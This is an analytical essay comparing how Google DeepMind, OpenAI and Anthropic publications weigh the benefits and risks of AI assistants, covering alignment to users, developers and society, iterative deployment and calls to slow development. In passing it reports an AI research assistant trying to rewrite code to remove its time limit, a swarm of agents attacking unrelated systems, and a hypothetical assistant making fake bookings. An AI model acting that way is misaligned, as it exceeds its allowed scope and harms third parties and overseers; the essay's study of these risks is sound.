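# How Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic weigh the benefits and risks of general AI assistants in their own publications

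## The documents and how they can be compared

General AI assistants take instructions in ordinary language, then plan and carry out tasks for the user, such as booking a restaurant or writing software. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make three of the best-known assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude), also publish their own accounts of how the technology may help and harm people. Some readers take these accounts as warnings and others as sales pitches. The three companies stress rather different dangers, and each sells the technology it describes, so it is fair to ask which risks each one acknowledges and how far its business explains the choice.

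### The three companies

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Google bought the original DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with an in-house team, Google Brain, in 2023. Alphabet has long earned most of its money from advertising. It also sells access to the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, office software and phones.

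OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit foundation controls it, and Microsoft is a large shareholder. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions, charges other firms for using its models, and has a growing advertising business. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), citing Wall Street Journal reporting, puts annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and the last quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First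 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it too is a public benefit corporation. It is strongest in sales to businesses. It had made a profit two quarters in a row when Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised its chief executive in September 2026. In November it listed on the Nasdaq exchange and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put its valuation at $1.5 trillion. Amazon and Google were both large investors before the listing, so Alphabet has had a financial stake in two of the three developers.

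### Eight documents in four years

OpenAI published the first of these documents, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, about three months after it released ChatGPT. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* followed in March 2023.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's contribution, is a different kind of document, with twenty chapters on topics ranging from alignment (making an AI system act as someone thinks it should) to carbon emissions. Most of its 57 authors are at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and a few are at universities and elsewhere.

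Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the later essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, describes what the world might look like if everything went right. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, sets out five kinds of danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, gives the length of the January essay as 20,000 words.

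On 8 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist set out the company's plan in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down, and in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what a law requiring them to do so might contain.

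| Document | Date | Author | Length | Intended reader | Term for the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* | February 2023 | OpenAI | about 1,500 words | General public (not stated) | AGI |
| *Core views on AI safety* | March 2023 | Anthropic | about 6,500 words | People newly aware of AI progress; policymakers and companies | Transformative AI |
| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | April 2024 | Gabriel and colleagues | about 270 pages, 211 of them before the bibliography | Developers, policymakers, academics, the public | Advanced AI assistant |
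| *Machines of Loving Grace* | October 2024 | Amodei | several thousand words | General public (not stated) | Powerful AI |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | Amodei | about 20,000 words | General public and US policymakers | Powerful AI |
| *Built for broad benefit* | June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | about 1,300 words | General public (not stated) | AGI, "personal AGI" |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | September 2026 | Amodei | several thousand words | Other AI companies, governments | Frontier AI |
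| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | November 2026 | Amodei | several thousand words | Legislators, other AI companies | Frontier AI |

Only Gabriel and colleagues name their audiences. They also suggest reading routes, the shortest of which takes ten minutes. Readers have to infer the other documents' audiences from the text. Amodei complains in January 2026 about US policymakers who deny that AI carries any risk, so he presumably hopes some of them will read him. Altman and Pachocki open with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s and do not seem to be addressing specialists.

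Amodei's essays count as company statements because Amodei uses them to announce what Anthropic will do, even though they are published on a personal website and use "I" throughout.

### A helper or a country

| Term | Source | Meaning | Did it exist at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Gabriel and colleagues | An artificial agent that people address in ordinary language, and whose job is to plan and carry out series of actions for a user, in one field or several, as that user expects | Early versions, from late 2023 |
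| AGI | OpenAI, 2023 | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | No |
| Powerful AI | Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | A model that beats Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do at a computer, works alone for hours or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | No; possibly one to two years off in January 2026 |

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its function, as any system that its designers intend to act as one. This definition still covers a system that malfunctions, for example by sending an email its user would never have approved. If an assistant had to succeed in doing what users expect, that system would no longer count as one, even though this is the kind of case an ethicist wants to discuss. The definition also includes no moral conditions, so a system can do harm and still be an assistant.

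The definitions of AGI and powerful AI are based on ability instead. OpenAI's is very vague because it doesn't specify what AGI must be smarter at, or which humans it must be smarter than. Altman and Pachocki do not define AGI, although one of their three goals is to give everyone on Earth one. Amodei, who dislikes the term AGI, defines powerful AI far more precisely. He lists its properties, which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and one could imagine testing a model against most of them.

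One product could meet all three definitions, since a model of Nobel standard that answers somebody's email is also that person's assistant. But each definition leads to different questions. The definition of an assistant mentions the user twice, as the person it acts for and as the person whose expectations it should meet. This makes it natural to ask whether users trust the assistant too much, tell it too much, or rely on it for company. Gabriel and colleagues ask these questions, and also consider people who have no assistant and what happens when millions of assistants interact.

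Amodei starts by asking the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who has to respond when a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. The adviser worries about what the country wants, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power, and whether its productivity would cause mass unemployment. The last worry on the list is "indirect effects". A national security adviser is unlikely to consider whether someone has become too attached to one of these people, so that kind of harm would fit only under "indirect effects".

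The picture of AI as a helper is also incomplete, because it assumes a user. A model that a company runs internally to build its next model has no user in the ordinary sense. Yet this process, known as recursive self-improvement, is one of the two reasons Amodei gives for wanting to slow down. In OpenAI's 2026 plan, Altman and Pachocki write both about AI that helps with a medical bill or an ageing parent and about building an automated AI researcher.

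### How much silence is worth

The main problem in comparing these texts is that they are different kinds of writing. Gabriel and colleagues' ten pages on the environment are about five times as long as OpenAI's entire 2023 essay and slightly longer than *Core views on AI safety*. A 1,500-word essay has to leave out most topics, so a topic may be missing only because there was no room for it.

There is also a large gap in length between OpenAI's two documents, which total fewer than 3,000 words, and Anthropic's, which total more than 30,000. Including the personal blog of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would narrow the gap somewhat. Simply counting omissions would therefore make Google DeepMind look more conscientious than Anthropic, and Anthropic more conscientious than OpenAI, regardless of what anyone at the three companies thought. An omission from a 20,000-word essay about risk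 deserves more weight than one from a two-page plan.

The items a company lists in a short text are better evidence of its priorities than the topics it omits, because limited space forces it to choose. For example, OpenAI names "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" near the top of its 2023 essay.

The long study's genre also puts it at a disadvantage. A chief executive can promise that the company will do something, while researchers, some of whom do not work for Google, can mostly just recommend it. The study is therefore likely to contain a lot of analysis and few commitments, and it would be unfair to read the lack of commitments as indifference on Google's part.

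The documents' dates also affect how they can be compared. Gabriel and colleagues concede that their study reflects the time in which it was written, that it may miss risks which later become obvious, and that it probably has blind spots because most of its writers are subject experts. In April 2024 they could not have analysed the incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

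### Degrees of acknowledgement

Asking only whether a document covers a risk would throw most of this away. A scale with five degrees keeps more of it:

- Absent. OpenAI's 2023 essay contains nothing on the environmental cost of AI.
- Set aside as minor. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the systems then available "pose an imminent concern".
- Mentioned. OpenAI puts "how to deal with job displacement" in a list of questions that society will face, and moves on.
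- Analysed. Gabriel and colleagues explain how assistants that each serve their own user loyally can leave everybody worse off. Each one can win a little extra for its user by defecting while the others cooperate, and if they all reason that way, cooperation collapses.
- Answered with a measure the company itself will take. Amodei commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.

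Each grade applies to one document at one date. In 2023, for example, OpenAI cited a cap on shareholder returns, which was meant to keep the company from making a catastrophic release in pursuit of profit. That answer receives the highest grade, although OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### An outside checklist

Comparing the companies only with one another would miss any risk that all three neglect. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of risks gathered from many published frameworks, helps here. It sorts them into seven domains:

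1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human–computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

A second classification in the repository sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after the system's release. For each document, one can note how far the company acknowledges the risks in each of the seven domains. This at least keeps the comparison from resting only on topics that the companies chose themselves.

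The checklist is less independent of Google DeepMind than of the other two. The 2024 study is the twenty-fourth framework in the catalogue, so some of the risks it would be checked against came from the study, and it should score well. Even so, the catalogue's summary of the study, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), helps show where the study's coverage is thin. The summary lists twenty risks: five under alignment, safety and misuse, eight in the relationship between user and assistant, and seven at the scale of society. None of them is specifically about an AI system escaping human control or a government using AI to seize power. The closest entries are assistants "misaligned with societal interests" and assistants that people use for malicious purposes.

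## Google DeepMind: an assistant must answer to its user, its developer and society

Iason Gabriel, the first author of the 2024 study, is a political philosopher who has worked at DeepMind since 2017. For a time he was the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that people who want to align AI should look for fair principles, which people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than the true moral principles, because people will keep disagreeing about what those are. In the 2024 study, he and his co-authors apply this idea to the question of whose wishes an assistant should follow, given that it works for one person, but a company builds it and other people have to live with what it does.

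### Acting before the evidence is in

Gabriel and colleagues begin with the problem that nobody can be sure how a new technology affects people until many of them use it, and by then it may be too late to change it much. In early 2024 they had reason to think that assistants would spread quickly, because large companies were already adding them to platforms with billions of users, and the underlying models kept surprising the people who built them. Researchers knew a fair amount about older assistants such as Siri, but they had little evidence about long-term use of newer ones, because hardly anyone had spent years with an assistant that could converse fluently.

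The authors try to anticipate moral problems instead of waiting for them to appear, an approach they call "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because much of what it covers did not exist when they wrote, and sociotechnical because it covers the technology, how people interact with it, and the institutions around both. They think that moral problems often become visible only at the level of institutions. For example, an assistant that is very good at getting hospital appointments could pass every laboratory test and please its user, with problems starting only when a million such assistants competed for the same appointments.

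The guesses are supposed to start from something known. Developers of recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, trained them on clicks, and some kept people engaged without doing them much good. The warning that assistants trained to please people will put pleasing them ahead of helping them extrapolates from that experience. The authors also cite the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that the further people's actions reach, the greater their duty to find out what those actions will do. On that view, a company as large as Google could not excuse itself later by saying it hadn't known.

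This is a good argument for trying to look ahead, but a weaker one for trusting the results. The paper describes many of its claims as "empirical conjectures". It says that experiments, and methods that involve the people affected, could add a lot and help with the blind spots it acknowledges. The extensive outside feedback it received came from other experts. Its closing list of twenty risks gives no probabilities or ranking, so a reader can't tell whether to worry more about lonely users or about assistants crashing a financial market.

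### Loyal, but not too loyal

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, then at Google Research, wrote the chapter on alignment. They separate the technical question of how to give an AI system values from the question of which values to give it, and address the second.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" proposes a compromise: an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits them when they ask it to and in the way they expect. Simply following instructions as the user means them is not enough, because people sometimes ask for things that would hurt them or that rest on a mistake. Developers in practice rely heavily on preferences, such as what people click on or which of two answers they like better, but preferences can also be misinformed or harmful. An assistant could instead pursue whatever is really best for its user, but the user might then lose control over their own life.

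That covers only two parties, but a user may want help with something that harms other people, so assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal", Gabriel and colleagues say. One way to set the limit is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Gabriel and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as a supporter of roughly this view, with "broad bounds set by society" and user choice inside them. They think this still leaves out the developer, whose own aims can shape what the assistant does. Companies want to make money, states have national goals, and even a lone programmer may want to spread an ideology or build a reputation.

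The four parties are the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The table applies these eight cases to an assistant that shops for people.

| Who gains | Who loses | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It nudges the shopper towards simpler tastes, which are easier to satisfy |
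| Assistant | Society | It wins shoppers over with false claims about products, which they then repeat to others |
| User | Society | It buys up a scarce medicine for one household |
| Developer | User | It recommends its maker's products over better ones |
| Developer | Society | It sends so many people to its maker's products that better competitors go out of business |
| Society | User | It refuses to order a foreign newspaper, on vague grounds of national security |
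| Nobody | User | It orders the wrong item and cannot cancel |
| Nobody | Society | It works badly for speakers of some languages, for no good reason |

The authors deliberately leave out two other combinations. In the first, an assistant favours its user over its own goals. They think this doesn't matter morally because they assume that such assistants have no moral standing. In the second, an assistant favours its user over its developer, for instance through strong privacy protections that deny the company valuable data. They say that such an assistant could be properly aligned and still fail commercially. This is a notable admission from researchers at a company that depends largely on advertising, though they discuss how such a product might get made only in a footnote.

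The word "disproportionately" matters because any useful assistant favours its user to some degree, and developers are entitled to some benefit too. The paper's standard for how much is too much is a set of principles that a society has reached through a fair process and that its members endorse. It notes that, at the time of writing, developers instead mostly chose the principles in private, drawing on company policy, legal guidelines and human rights documents. They also hired raters to judge the answers of models in training, but the raters could be very unlike the people who would use the model, and averaging their judgements tends to underrepresent minority views.

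Gabriel and colleagues make a similar complaint about a framework that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021, under which an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They say it has worked well for chatbots but doubt that it is enough for assistants that act in the world, partly because it gives no satisfactory way to settle conflicts between people. If someone asks an assistant about a neighbour's illness, for example, an honest and helpful answer might violate the neighbour's privacy. Gabriel and colleagues don't think the assistant should subtract the harm to one person from the benefit to the other, because people have rights that should not be weighed in this way.

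The chapter suggests that a fair process could involve asking representative samples of people for their values, holding democratic deliberations, working out what people would choose under hypothetical conditions, or criticising and improving existing social practices. These methods might give different answers, and the chapter contains no rule for choosing between them. A developer who accepted everything in it would know what kind of justification to look for, but not what limits to set.

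### Buying a phone

Shopping is a realistic test. A few weeks after the study came out, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced the company's plans for AI agents by saying "Let's start with shopping" (Hendrix, 2024, *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*).

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a good phone with long battery life for under $500. The assistant's developer also makes phones. A rival's phone costs $420 and has the longest battery life, but the assistant lists its developer's $480 model first and calls it a great match. The shopper buys it and is happy with it.

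The developer sold a phone, but the shopper paid $60 more for a worse battery and never found out. If alignment means following instructions, the assistant still counts as aligned, since the phone is good, lasts a fairly long time and costs less than $500. The preference data would not show the problem either, because the shopper clicked "buy" and may leave a good rating. It appears only when one compares what the developer and the shopper each gained or lost. This is the fourth case in the table.

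Whether an assistant favours its developer disproportionately depends partly on what the user can reasonably expect. The hidden bias towards the developer's phone is objectionable because the shopper reasonably expected the assistant to serve their interests. If that phone really had been the best one, recommending it would have been fine. If the shopper had opened an assistant inside the developer's own online shop, they would have expected to see its phones first, and it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them. Many cases are less clear, such as an assistant that breaks ties in its maker's favour, or one that mentions in small print that it earns a commission. The four-party account helps one ask the right questions about these cases, but the answers have to come from consumer law or from the fair process, which may not exist yet.

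The number of shoppers matters too. One bad recommendation costs one person $60, but a slight bias in the assistant's recommendations across hundreds of millions of purchases could shut out companies with better products. Even people who have never used the assistant would then have worse phones to choose from.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and one of the study's outside authors, gave Hendrix an example of the opposite failure, an assistant that is too loyal. Someone asks for a table at a quiet restaurant for their anniversary. The assistant books the table, then makes fifty more reservations under false names so that the room will be empty. The user asked for nothing wrong and got what they wanted, but the assistant harmed the restaurant and its other customers.

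### Helpful and dangerous for the same reasons

Alongside the twenty risks, Gabriel and colleagues list eighteen opportunities, including faster scientific research, expert advice for people who could not otherwise get it, and better outcomes for disabled people. Gabriel told Scientific American that agents could do mundane tasks, leaving people free for relationships and personal growth.

An assistant is useful because it can carry out a long series of steps alone, but this also means its user may not notice a mistake until it is too late. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. Only the in-house team should see the brief, but the assistant misses this and sends it to others. Asking first would have prevented the mistake, but an assistant that checks everything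 with its user is of little use.

Fluent language lets people use an assistant without training, but it can also lead them to believe that the assistant has feelings or deserves their trust. Personalisation is perhaps the hardest case, because good advice depends on knowing a lot about the person. Gabriel told Axios in *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024) that an agent could use such knowledge to give people advice they like instead of good advice. The study has chapters on the resulting questions of influence, relationships, trust and privacy.

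Many of the opportunities and risks mirror each other. Assistants could check facts or spread falsehoods, and they could help fight climate change or add to emissions. Vallor told Hendrix that weighing total benefits against total harms would not be enough, because a long list of benefits can justify almost any design if nobody asks who receives them and who bears the harms. The authors also hold that a gain for one person doesn't automatically make up for a violation of somebody else's rights.

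This is sensible, but if nobody weighs the total benefits against the total risks, nobody can conclude that the risks are greater and that developers should not build assistants at all. Still, "assistant" covers everything from a calendar tool to an artificial companion, so a single verdict on all of them might not mean much. The paper does reject particular designs, such as assistants that pass themselves off as human.

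### Recommendations that bind nobody

The study ends with twenty-four recommendations, most of them for developers and policymakers. Some are fairly specific:

- Developers can give outside security researchers access to their models before release.
- They can also build systems for quickly disabling or limiting an assistant if people find an unforeseen way to misuse it.
- They should study how users depend on a product and reduce the harm if they later withdraw it.
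- Policymakers should consider laws against deceptive impersonation of humans.
- Developers and policymakers can set up incident reporting, so that companies learn from one another's failures.

In the conclusion, Gabriel and colleagues also suggest that governments could set up public agencies to evaluate the most advanced systems, and say that developers have good reasons to allow outside audits.

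Other recommendations are much vaguer. For example, developers "may consider" limiting assistants' use of first-person language and "could consider" how their design choices affect users' autonomy. The verbs are mostly "should", "can" and "could". The study sets no deadlines, specifies no test results that would stop a release, and makes nobody at Google responsible for reporting on progress. None of the recommendations binds anyone, including Google. On the scale of acknowledgement used for this comparison, the study analyses a great many risks but hardly ever names a measure that Google itself will take to address one.

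Gabriel nevertheless told TIME for its 2024 profile *Iason Gabriel* that the study would influence how Google designs its AI systems and the rules that govern them. The company's own summary is also firmer than the list of recommendations. In it, Gabriel and colleagues write that "limits must be set on this technology", whereas the recommendations largely leave others to decide what most of those limits should be.

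"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" leaves room for rejecting some kinds of assistant. It says early on that ethics should include asking "what ought to be built", and its conclusion describes the study as an inquiry into which kinds of assistant there is reason to build. However, neither the chapters on method and alignment nor the final recommendations consider building none, or waiting until researchers know more. The paper comes closest when it discusses what to do after release, when a developer might shut down part of a system that turns out to be harmful. One recommendation tells developers and policymakers to act quickly while there is a "window of opportunity" to develop beneficial assistants. It asks for prompt research and public discussion rather than a faster launch.

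### The authors since 2024

In the July 2024 interview with Hendrix, the two authors differed over how much to expect from companies. Gabriel suggested that an assistant that flatters its users might look like a wonderful product, but that no effort focused on one could be viable in the long term. If so, building ethical assistants would eventually also be good business. This is more optimistic than the study, in which he and Keeling warned that economic incentives could well produce assistants that people like but that fall far short of what would be good for them.

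Vallor was blunter and said that the incentives in the commercial AI sector are "misaligned with the outcomes that we're seeking". She also objected to the word "we", which she had used herself, because a few governments and large companies hold most of the power to decide. She wanted developers to accept duties of care, as doctors do, and the public to share in the decisions instead of having "a voice, but not a say". The study's appeal to fair deliberation seems to need something like this, since a company can ask a representative sample of the public for its views and then ignore them.

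By August 2025, when Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues published their comment in *Nature*, they could cite real incidents. An AI research assistant facing a strict time limit had tried to rewrite the code to remove it, and a tribunal had held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had wrongly offered a customer. The comment proposed a starting rule that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. This would forbid an assistant from hacking into a shop's computers to get a better price. It would not necessarily forbid an assistant from favouring its maker's phones, because that depends on what the law requires of the developer, and the comment accepts that the law is sometimes silent or ambiguous.

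The article was also firmer in tone than the study. It said developers "must" invest in more realistic tests, including long-term trials with users, where the study had mostly said what they should or could do. It called for the industry to certify agents as safe before deployment and suggested that some agents might police others. It also described the developer as a third party that is always present when a person deals with an AI system, with goals that may or may not match the user's. These demands appeared in a journal and did not commit Google to meeting them.

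In a talk at Oxford titled *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argued that "helpful, honest and harmless" and obedience to human intentions are both incomplete, and that the usual justifications for them are of the wrong kind. He and Keeling published a paper with the same title that year, which treats alignment as the fair treatment of everyone's claims.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), a later paper by other writers, takes up the four-party account and points out that a developer chooses every feature of an assistant and can change it later. An assistant that gives the phone shopper honest advice today could give biased advice after an update. Checking its behaviour once is therefore not enough, so the paper proposes holding developers to something like a fiduciary duty, the obligation a trustee has to act in someone else's interest. Such a duty would address the concern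 about developers raised in the study, and somebody might be able to enforce it.

Technical staff at DeepMind use the four-party account to assess how models behave, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian profile. Huxiu also reports that Gabriel has become more relaxed about human-like AI and now accepts that users may choose some risks for themselves, a small shift towards the user among the four parties.

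Two of the study's other authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, suggest with Bratton in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model, and that people will have to learn to govern them. The four-party account may not handle this well. For example, buying a phone might involve the shopper's assistant, a price-comparison agent and the seller's agent, each from a different company. If the shopper ends up with the wrong phone, it may be very hard to tell which developer gained at their expense.

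## OpenAI: wide access and gradual release make general AI safer

The Google DeepMind study is mostly about how an assistant should behave once people have it. OpenAI's essays address the earlier decision of whether to release such systems at all, to whom, and how quickly. Since 2023 the company has argued for what it calls iterative deployment, the idea that releasing each new system widely is itself a safety measure because people learn from it how to handle the next one. OpenAI still defended the idea in 2026, but by that November it had added so many conditions that the argument was rather different.

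### The 2023 argument

*Planning for AGI and beyond* reads more like a statement of intent than an argument, but it contains three premises and a conclusion:

1. The benefits of AGI are so great that stopping its development for ever is neither possible nor desirable.
2. A gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because it gives people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws.
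3. Nobody can plan the transition in advance, since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. The company and society have to learn by using weaker systems while the stakes are low.
4. Therefore OpenAI should release successively stronger systems, with growing caution as they approach AGI.

Someone who wants a twenty-year pause can agree that development shouldn't stop forever. OpenAI itself expected that leading developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, partly so that society could adapt. The essay's only real argument against a long delay is that everyone would have to wait for the benefits.

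The case for a gradual transition is stronger. If AI takes over a little more office work each year, a government can see the change and respond, which it could hardly do if the same change took one summer. But releasing products may not make the transition gradual. How suddenly new abilities arrive depends on what developers train, and a popular product attracts money and competitors that may speed up the training. OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

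OpenAI's favourite example of learning from release is GPT-2, an early language model. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that the company was nervous about publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run it. The worry turned out to be misplaced, and Altman credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. OpenAI had overestimated a danger and discovered this with little harm, so the case is weak evidence that release will reveal dangers a company has underestimated.

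OpenAI also gave safety as a reason for working on the strongest systems itself. It thought its best safety work had come from its most capable models, so a company that worked only on small ones would learn less.

OpenAI wrote that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", although some people in the field thought they were fictitious. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance shifted between the benefits of releasing systems and harms such as helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and speeding up a race. It did not say how it would measure such a shift or who would be responsible for deciding. It also supported some precautions before release, including public standards for when to stop a training run and, at some point, an agreed limit on how fast the computing power for new models grows. These precautions,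 like the audits it promised, were mostly meant for later.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, compared OpenAI's essay to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a bit unfair, because burning oil did harm all along, whereas the ChatGPT of 2023 was never going to end civilisation. A company can reasonably carry on as normal while its products are fairly safe and become more careful later, but it needs some way to tell when to make that change, and OpenAI's essay did not give one.

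### What Altman changed in the draft

Altman showed a draft of the essay to several outside readers, including Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares later published his comments alongside the draft and final wording, but left out some passages of the draft at Altman's request.

| Subject | Draft | Soares's comment | Published essay |
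|---|---|---|---|
| What AGI should amplify | "Human will" | Raising everyone's power at once is a bit like spoiling a child | "Humanity" |
| Main dangers | Misuse and drastic accidents | Agreed, and later added that accidents are the much greater risk | Adds "societal disruption" |
| If harms come to outweigh benefits | OpenAI would significantly change its plans | Too vague | It would change its plans "around continuous deployment" |
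| Safety and capability | They often have to advance together | Capability is far ahead, and keeping the present ratio would be fatal | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
| Who should have access | Everyone, widely and fairly | In the short term, like "a nuclear bomb in every household" | Unchanged |

Soares thought that Altman had deleted text and rephrased sentences to make them acceptable to people with other views, but had hardly changed his position on the main disagreements. The table is consistent with this. Soares also doubted that releasing weaker systems would make the arrival of stronger ones smoother, and Altman made few changes to the relevant sentences.

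The essay became somewhat more cautious between the draft and publication, especially about whether safety research was keeping up. The edits can't show why, because any of the ten people Altman thanked for reviewing drafts might have asked for them. Those reviewers included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and two members of OpenAI's board. The edits also can't show what Altman expected OpenAI to do, because a company can write that safety should progress faster relative to capability without committing to any particular action.

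The most interesting edit made OpenAI's promise about changing its plans clearer, as Soares had wanted, but also narrower. Readers could have taken the draft to cover how OpenAI builds AI, while the final version covers only how OpenAI releases it, although the danger in 2026 appeared before release.

### Electricity for everyone

Altman and Pachocki's June 2026 plan appears under two titles. It is "Built for broad benefit: our plan" on OpenAI's own page, but "Built to benefit everyone: our plan" in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*. The second title is close to that of *Built to benefit everyone*, an earlier post by OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), about the company's restructuring. OpenAI may have renamed the plan after publishing it, or somebody may have confused the two posts.

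The plan compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. People there had hauled water, washed clothes by hand and ended much of their day at sunset, until electric pumps and lights changed that. Electricity later helped medicine and engineering advance, which contributed to the average lifespan rising by about 23 years by the end of the century. Altman and Pachocki admit that the benefits reached people unevenly. They think electricity mattered most for what people chose to do with it, and conclude that everyone should be able to use as much AI as they need.

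The comparison with electricity is reasonable for the benefits of access but poor for the risks. Faulty wiring can burn down a farmhouse, but electricity doesn't pursue its own aims or help anyone design a pathogen. A footnote about cars partly addresses these risks. Cars became broadly beneficial, the authors write, only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests. They want similar protections, which they call resilience, for AI.

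OpenAI has three main goals in the plan:

- It wants to build an automated AI researcher. The authors think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, together with its staff, by March 2028.
- It wants to speed up science, productivity and economic growth, while working to ensure that people share widely in the gains.
- It wants to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" to use in whatever way they choose.

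OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, even though it worries about AI moving too fast. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people won't make enough progress on it unless AI systems help them test ideas and find mistakes. But the same systems could also speed up the rest of AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this kind of automation because it is unclear whether alignment would keep pace.

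The authors return most often to the danger of concentrated power. They don't want a few companies, governments or individuals to control most of the technology and the gains, and they believe that spreading power also makes the world safer because more people can then help build defences. They give much less space to loss of control. They say that automating everything would be dangerous and that powerful systems must stay under human control, but they don't describe how control might fail.

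Altman and Pachocki also support an international organisation that would coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow development when safety work falls behind. They want it because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete, which is a good reason. In 2023 OpenAI hoped developers would coordinate among themselves. The later plan would create a body to help them do this, but Altman and Pachocki don't explain who would belong to it, who could order a slowdown, or what would happen to a developer that refused.

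### From another tool to extreme caution

OpenAI's tone did not change steadily between the two essays. In February 2025, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that AGI was, in one sense, "just another tool". He accepted that safety and individual empowerment would sometimes conflict, and leaned towards empowerment because he saw the likely alternative as authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. He also raised a worry absent from the 2023 essay, that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

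That June, Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "the takeoff has started" and that it was, so far, much less weird than it seemed it should be. He proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, which is more cautious than the title suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, found much good in the essay but complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

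By November OpenAI sounded more worried. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic", wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down. But it wanted minimal additional regulation for nearly all uses of the AI that existed then. In April 2026 Altman went a little further in *Our principles*, writing that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, which was almost the reverse of his position fourteen months earlier.

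The intended reader also affects which risks appear. Five days before the electricity essay, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda for governments that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulative conversations with teenagers, deepfakes, and data centres that raise electricity prices. Hardly any of these are in the plan for the general public. Someone who read only the plan would underestimate how many risks OpenAI was willing to discuss that month.

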